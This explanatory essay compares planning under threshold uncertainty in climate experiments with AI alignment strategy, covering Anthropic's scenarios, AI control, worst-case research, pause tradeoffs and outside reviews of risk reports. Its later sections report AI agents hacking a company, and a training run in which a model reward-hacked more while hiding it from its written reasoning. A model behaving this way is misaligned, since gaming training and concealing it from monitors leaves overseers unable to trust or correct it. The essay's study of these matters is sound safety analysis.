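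Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 they could not spend. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each, representing ordinary emission cuts, and up to ten more at €1 each, representing carbon removal. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost about €15. Before buying, the students could announce non-binding targets and pledges. Nobody told them the game was about climate.

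| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

Students did far worse when the threshold was uncertain, but no worse when only the size of the loss was. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips and a loss of €15, they proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged 158 between them, but bought 77, which was below even the lowest possible threshold.

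This happens because of the prices. Suppose a group has bought more than 100 chips and the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more chip reduces the group's risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought more. If the threshold is instead known to be 150 and the group has bought 149 chips, the next chip saves its buyer €15.

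By the same reasoning, groups should be able to cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss.

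Ambiguity aversion can't explain these failures, because the students knew that every value in the range was equally likely. The results support Lackner's view that free riding can cause delay without false hope about removal. They count against the suggestion that removal largely avoids this problem. Removal also needed only money in this game, yet most students facing the widest range bought only the ten cheap chips or none. The game doesn't test mitigation deterrence, because removal was always available and always worked.

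New information might help if it arrives early enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range received a warning that narrowed it.

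| What the group knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold was $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 70% |

The narrower warning raised contributions, but with ten groups of each kind, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warnings may also come too late for cuts to work.

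### Who loses, and whether anyone can correct the mistake

Today's high emitters may find a gamble on removal attractive because others would bear most of the harm if it failed, just as leaders may gamble when their own losses are limited. Anderson and Peters expect the worst effects to fall on poor, climate-vulnerable communities that emit little. Many of the people affected are not yet born. A government that fully counted their losses would require a higher probability of success before relying on removal than one that considered only its current voters.

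The gamble is worse because the scenarios need the most removal late in the century, long after the emissions it is supposed to cancel. Lamb and colleagues expect the world to use up its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C by about 2030, when novel removal will still be small even if all goes well. The early growth of novel removal can still serve as a signpost. The gap between the 8.4 million tonnes in the pipeline and the 70 million in the scenarios is a bad sign, and so is the market's dependence on Microsoft, which has bought 82% of novel removal credits and recently adjusted the pace of its purchases.

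Using several removal methods makes a plan less vulnerable to the failure of any one, but the methods can also fail together. Direct air capture and bioenergy with carbon capture both need underground CO₂ storage, and almost every method needs funding. Forests don't need underground storage, but fire, drought and pests can release their carbon.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. If governments emit more now and removal fails, they have no other way to take the extra CO₂ back. If they cut emissions quickly and removal then succeeds, they will have paid more than necessary to meet the original limit, but they can use the removal to go below it. In the Carbon Brief scenario where removal adds to the cuts instead of replacing them, warming in 2100 is close to 1.2°C, about the level in 2021.

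## Plans for advanced AI when the difficulty of the problem is unknown

AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and nobody knows how hard it will be to make these systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers call this the *alignment* problem, and they call a system that pursues something else *misaligned*. Most plans for advanced AI rely on the problem being easy enough to solve with the methods and time available, much as climate plans rely on carbon removal. Climate scientists can say how many tonnes must be removed, but AI researchers face deep uncertainty because they disagree about what a solution would have to do.

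Today's AI systems provide only limited evidence about how hard the problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models were fairly well aligned, but that he was still very worried about later ones. He used a graph by his colleague Chris Olah, on which the difficulty of AI safety ranges from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Success with current models is evidence against the hardest end of that range only if later models pose the same kind of problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests.

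### Planning for easy, middling and hard cases

Anthropic (2023) set out an early plan for this uncertainty in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard the problem is | What Anthropic proposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough | Help people benefit from AI, and deal with misuse and disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find the dangers and develop safer ways to train AI |
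| Pessimistic | Nobody can make very advanced AI safe | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that nobody builds it |

This avoids the mistake of dropping a column from the decision table. It also fits the method of weighting scenarios by impact, because safety research can change the outcome most in the intermediate scenario.

However, the company builds frontier models in all three scenarios. If the pessimistic one is true, this work may bring the danger closer before anyone recognises it. The plan for that scenario therefore also depends on two favourable conditions, that clear evidence arrives in time and that the company is willing to act on it even if doing so seriously harms the company. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, doubts that the company would be willing, arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to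 underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly argues that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are far harder than that, things look grim for everyone. So although the company planned for three scenarios, it is best prepared for the middle one.

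Anthropic's more recent documents are about particular models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the case for low misalignment risk into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as capabilities changing suddenly as models grow. A planner using Dewar's method would recognise these as load-bearing assumptions, and writing them down lets outsiders challenge them. But a case that present models are safe doesn't establish which of the three scenarios is true. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals has no goal for alignment, so outsiders also have no stated target for judging its progress there.

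### Assuming the worst

Some researchers deliberately work on the hard end of the range of possible difficulty. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes how he proposes a way to train AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system. If he can, he changes the proposal and tries again. This gives quick feedback because a researcher can reject an idea without building a dangerous system to test it.

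In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) of Redwood Research distinguishes several reasons to focus on the worst case. One is that a capable, misaligned system might search for weaknesses in its safeguards, so that a rare flaw matters far more than its frequency suggests. Another is that researchers may find the worst case easier to reason about than an average over cases whose probabilities they don't know.

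Redwood has applied the same attitude to safeguards in its work on *AI control*. Developers design monitoring and restrictions that should prevent disaster even if the model is trying to get round them. If the model turns out to be well aligned, the developers have lost some time and convenience. Control therefore hedges against failed alignment, although it relies on the model being unable to defeat the safeguards.

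Assuming the worst can still waste effort. Suppose existing methods would be enough in 70% of possible situations. A project with a 5% chance of finding a method that works in every situation raises the chance of success by 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 percentage points. A less ambitious project that is sure to extend the existing methods to 73% of situations raises it by 3 points. The ambitious project is better if its chance of success is above 10%, or if existing methods cover far fewer situations than the researchers think.

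The assumption is also much better suited to choosing research than to deciding whether to build advanced AI. A researcher who rejects a proposal because of a far-fetched failure loses only that proposal. But a government that followed maximin would have to compare the worst result of building advanced AI with the worst result of trying to stop, which can also be bad.

### Luck and political will

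Holden Karnofsky (2023), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe with fairly limited safety measures and some luck. He did not assume the luck would come, which distinguishes his argument from wishful planning. If the difficulty could lie almost anywhere on Olah's graph, the outcome may be close enough for some modest measures to matter.

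Suppose the problem's difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the world succeeds if its safety effort at least matches the difficulty. Raising effort from 50 to 55 then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who is sure that the difficulty is above 90 would think the same increase worthless. So people who disagree about whether ordinary safety work is worth doing may disagree only about how difficult the problem is.

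OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and Benton thinks it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had no incident as severe. A company that avoids a severe incident through luck can easily mistake this for evidence that its precautions are adequate.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), also of Redwood Research, treats political will as the central unknown instead and matches plans to how much of it exists. With the most political will, governments agree internationally to slow AI development for long enough to work on safety. With less, a single government helps the leading developer, or the developer uses its own lead over rivals to work on safety. With the least, a small group of concerned staff works inside a company that doesn't take the danger very seriously.

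This is a sensible way to avoid relying on political will that may never appear. A safety technique that ten employees can apply with few resources will also be useful if governments intervene, whereas a detailed treaty is useless unless governments sign it. But political will can change, partly because of what planners do. If everyone prepares only for weak political will, no treaty will be ready when it strengthens. Cotra reports that by September 2026 a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some training to improve safety, so a plan that assumed companies would never slow down already needed revision.

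### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy of 2022 starts from a much bleaker estimate. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the strategy assumes that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. On this view, people should still increase the chance of survival as much as they can, and measure their progress in log odds.

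Yudkowsky rejects the argument that someone with a clever scheme should act as if it will work because everyone is doomed otherwise. He objects partly because such assumptions pile up, as in his earlier dialogue about drones. He also thinks that schemes that look moderately promising on paper almost never work in a new and difficult field, and that desperate ones often do harm and use up resources. As in 2021, he wants people to keep an accurate picture of their situation and prepare for an unspecified surprise, which is more likely than the specific one a scheme depends on.

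This argument depends on probabilities and side effects, so it could be wrong in a particular case. It doesn't count against a scheme that needs few resources, harms nobody and has a real chance of working. Yudkowsky's advice is strongest against schemes whose supporters defend them only on the grounds that all the alternatives are hopeless.

The error rate of forecasts like Yudkowsky's also matters, since any rescue would depend on his forecast being wrong. *3rd discussion*, notes on a conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Companies now sell rides in driverless taxis, so that forecast failed. But the error was mainly about how soon two technologies would arrive, and it doesn't show that alignment is easier than he thought.

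According to the same notes, which Yudkowsky had not checked, he puts the chance of rescue by a "miracle" below 10%. He attributes much of this to humanity being unprepared to use a miracle, rather than to miracles being so rare. If there were a 40% chance of a suitable surprise and a 20% chance of being able to use it, the chance of rescue would be 8%. Doubling either figure would raise that to 16%, and people can work on the second.

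### Counting progress in log odds

The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. If *p* is the probability of survival, then

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Doubling the odds adds exactly one unit, or *bit*, whatever *p* was to begin with.

| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
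| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Part of the purpose of "death with dignity" is psychological. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes it as a change of goal for people who become demoralised when they think survival is unlikely whatever they do. They replace "humanity survives", which is either met or not, with "my actions increase the log odds", which can be met to any degree. Keeping the old goal and becoming more hopeful about it instead risks wishful thinking.

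When the effects of acts on the overall chance of survival are known, ranking the acts by probability or by log odds gives the same order, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. The rankings can differ when the effects depend on how hard the problem is.

Suppose alignment is either very hard, with a 0.1% chance of survival, or middling, with a 50% chance. One project doubles the odds of survival if the problem is very hard, and another raises the chance from 50% to 60% if the problem is middling. Neither helps in the other scenario. Measured in log-odds, the first project adds one bit in its scenario and the second adds only 0.58 bits in its own. But if the scenarios are equally likely, the first adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds 5. The first project is the better choice only if the problem is more than 99% likely to be very hard.

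Averaging log odds over scenarios can also lead a planner to accept or refuse a gamble for the wrong reason. Suppose one policy gives a 10% chance of survival in every scenario, and another gives either 0.1% or 50%, with equal probability. The second gives about a 25% chance overall, yet its average log odds (base 2) are −5.0, against −3.2 for the first. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second. The planner must work out each policy's overall probability before converting it to log odds, and the conversion then doesn't change which policy ranks higher.

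Log odds are more useful for dividing credit when survival needs many contributions. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, ten projects that each double the odds would raise it to about 51%. The first to finish adds only 0.1 percentage points and the last adds nearly 17, but removing any one of the ten would leave the chance at 34%. All ten are equally necessary, so it makes sense to credit each with one bit.

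### When gloom lowers the odds

In that example, the value of each project depends on whether the other nine go ahead. A group that expects no help will see a gain of 0.1 percentage points and may decide not to bother, while a group that expects the other nine to finish will see a gain of 17 points. If all ten groups expect the others to give up, they may all give up, which would make their expectations correct.

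The preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* credits the researcher Andrew Critch with the point that if people think AI developers can't coordinate, they won't try to, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky agrees and adds that some leading developers seemed to him to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He advises anyone who shares this preference to join forces with whoever is ahead, even if this only delays the end of the world by a year.

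Critch's point gives planners a reason to look for ways to cooperate before declaring cooperation impossible, but not a reason to believe it will succeed. As with James's climber, confidence can change the odds only where the outcome depends on what people do. Governments may sign a treaty because they expect others to sign, but optimism cannot make alignment technically easier. Announcing false optimism could also backfire if it persuades governments that they don't need a treaty.

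*Possible miracles* (Akash, 2022) responds to pessimism more practically by listing 19 things that might go unexpectedly well, divided into three groups.

- New people or better training might produce a new approach to alignment.
- Alignment might be easier than expected. For example, researchers might find a model's inner workings easier to interpret as it nears human ability, or current tools might be good enough.
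- There might be more time. AI companies might agree to do less work on capabilities, or a shortage of computing power might slow them down.

Akash then works backwards from each possibility to projects that would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. From the same list, one researcher might decide to build a secure environment for observing failures, and another to arrange meetings between safety researchers and company leaders. Akash worries that the word "miracle" suggests a chance of less than 1% and encourages people to wait and hope, when the exercise is meant to help them find projects to work on.

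If each item independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 62%. That would be far too high an estimate of the chance of survival, because several items depend on the same fact, such as whether a model's good behaviour carries over when its abilities grow quickly, and few of them would be enough on their own.

One hope on the list was that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would stop improving before it became dangerous. That looks much weaker in 2026. Another was that accidents would lead AI companies to take safety more seriously, and the slower training that Cotra describes did follow a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This is limited good news, because it came with evidence that the models were hard to control.

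### Pausing and proceeding both need luck

Pausing AI development and continuing it both rely on favourable conditions that nobody has confirmed, though advocates of each sometimes present their own course as the cautious one.

| | Proceeding | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| About the problem | It is easy enough to solve in the time left | More time will lead to better solutions |
| About other people | Companies will slow down if the evidence turns bad | Governments will agree to stop and keep to the agreement |
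| About warning signs | Dangers will show up while people can still correct them | Inspectors will detect secret projects |
| About what comes next | Methods that work now will work on stronger models | Developers won't rush ahead when the pause ends |

MIRI's approach falls in the second column. Its 2024 communications strategy is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it thinks a shutdown is the only way to prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. It admits that persuading governments won't be easy but considers this the most viable approach.

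In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that Earth was never going to coordinate that well. But if MIRI is right that technical work can't succeed in time, it has no other option, like the town with only sandbags, so even a small chance of achieving a worldwide halt justifies trying. Someone who thinks current methods will probably work should demand much better odds before pursuing a halt.

The invented figures below show how much depends on this. Each is 100 times the chance of a good outcome, minus 2 for the benefits lost during a pause. A pause that breaks down is worse than none because less careful developers catch up while the leaders wait.

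| Difficulty of alignment | Proceed | Pause that holds | Pause that breaks down | Break-even chance that the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 94 | 90 | Never worthwhile |
| Middling | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 5 | 45 | 2 | 0.07 |
| All three equally likely | 53 | 73 | 44 | 0.32 |

Two people could agree that a pause has a 30% chance of holding and still disagree about whether to attempt one, because one thinks alignment is hard and the other thinks it is moderately hard. They would seem to be arguing about politics when they actually disagreed about the technical problem.

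Aversion to known risks has little effect here, because the outcomes are close to all-or-nothing. A planner who squares probabilities has almost the same break-even point in the last row as one who maximises expected utility. Ambiguity aversion matters much more, but whether it favours pausing or proceeding depends on what the planner doesn't know. If the pause has a known 50% chance of holding and the difficulty is completely unknown, the worst case is hard alignment, where pausing is worth 23.5 and proceeding 5, so maxmin expected utility favours pausing. If instead the three difficulties are known to be equally likely and the chance that the pause holds is completely unknown, the worst case for pausing is certain breakdown. Pausing is then worth 44 and proceeding 53, so the same rule favours proceeding.

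The table also leaves out intermediate options. Governments could develop ways to verify a pause before deciding whether to have one, which would make a pause more likely to hold. Companies could agree in advance to stop if tests gave certain results. Both steps are useful across most of the range of difficulty, although the second needs tests that can distinguish a safe model from one that has merely learned to pass them.

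### Safety conditions that may not last

An AI system might be safe today because it has no harmful aims, because people could stop it from acting on them if it did, or because it is too weak to do much damage. A plan that relies on that weakness will need another basis for safety as capabilities grow.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment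 training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't show that the safeguards would fail, only that outside reviewers couldn't yet base the conclusion on them. METR had already given some weight to limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered much weaker models.

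An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk could rise once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable enough, to be misaligned and to get past its safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 1,000. Once models are certain to be capable enough, it rises to one in 100, even if alignment and safeguards are as good as before. If the same increase in capability also makes the safeguards fail half the time, it rises to one in 20. A developer that kept its original estimate because its training methods and safeguards hadn't changed would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

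The capability condition also has signposts. Anthropic treats AI that can automate AI research as an early warning threshold, because such automation could make later capabilities arrive much faster. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had crossed this threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but not yet significantly accelerating it from end to end. Both companies' safety cases therefore need regular updates, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

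Developers can also damage a favourable condition by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the writing reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (scoring well in training without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

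According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's longer report, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. This was one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

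If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who looked only at the words the model used would have thought the problem was shrinking. In the terms of assumption-based planning, the penalty acted on the signpost instead of the behaviour. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so that people can still see unwelcome thoughts.
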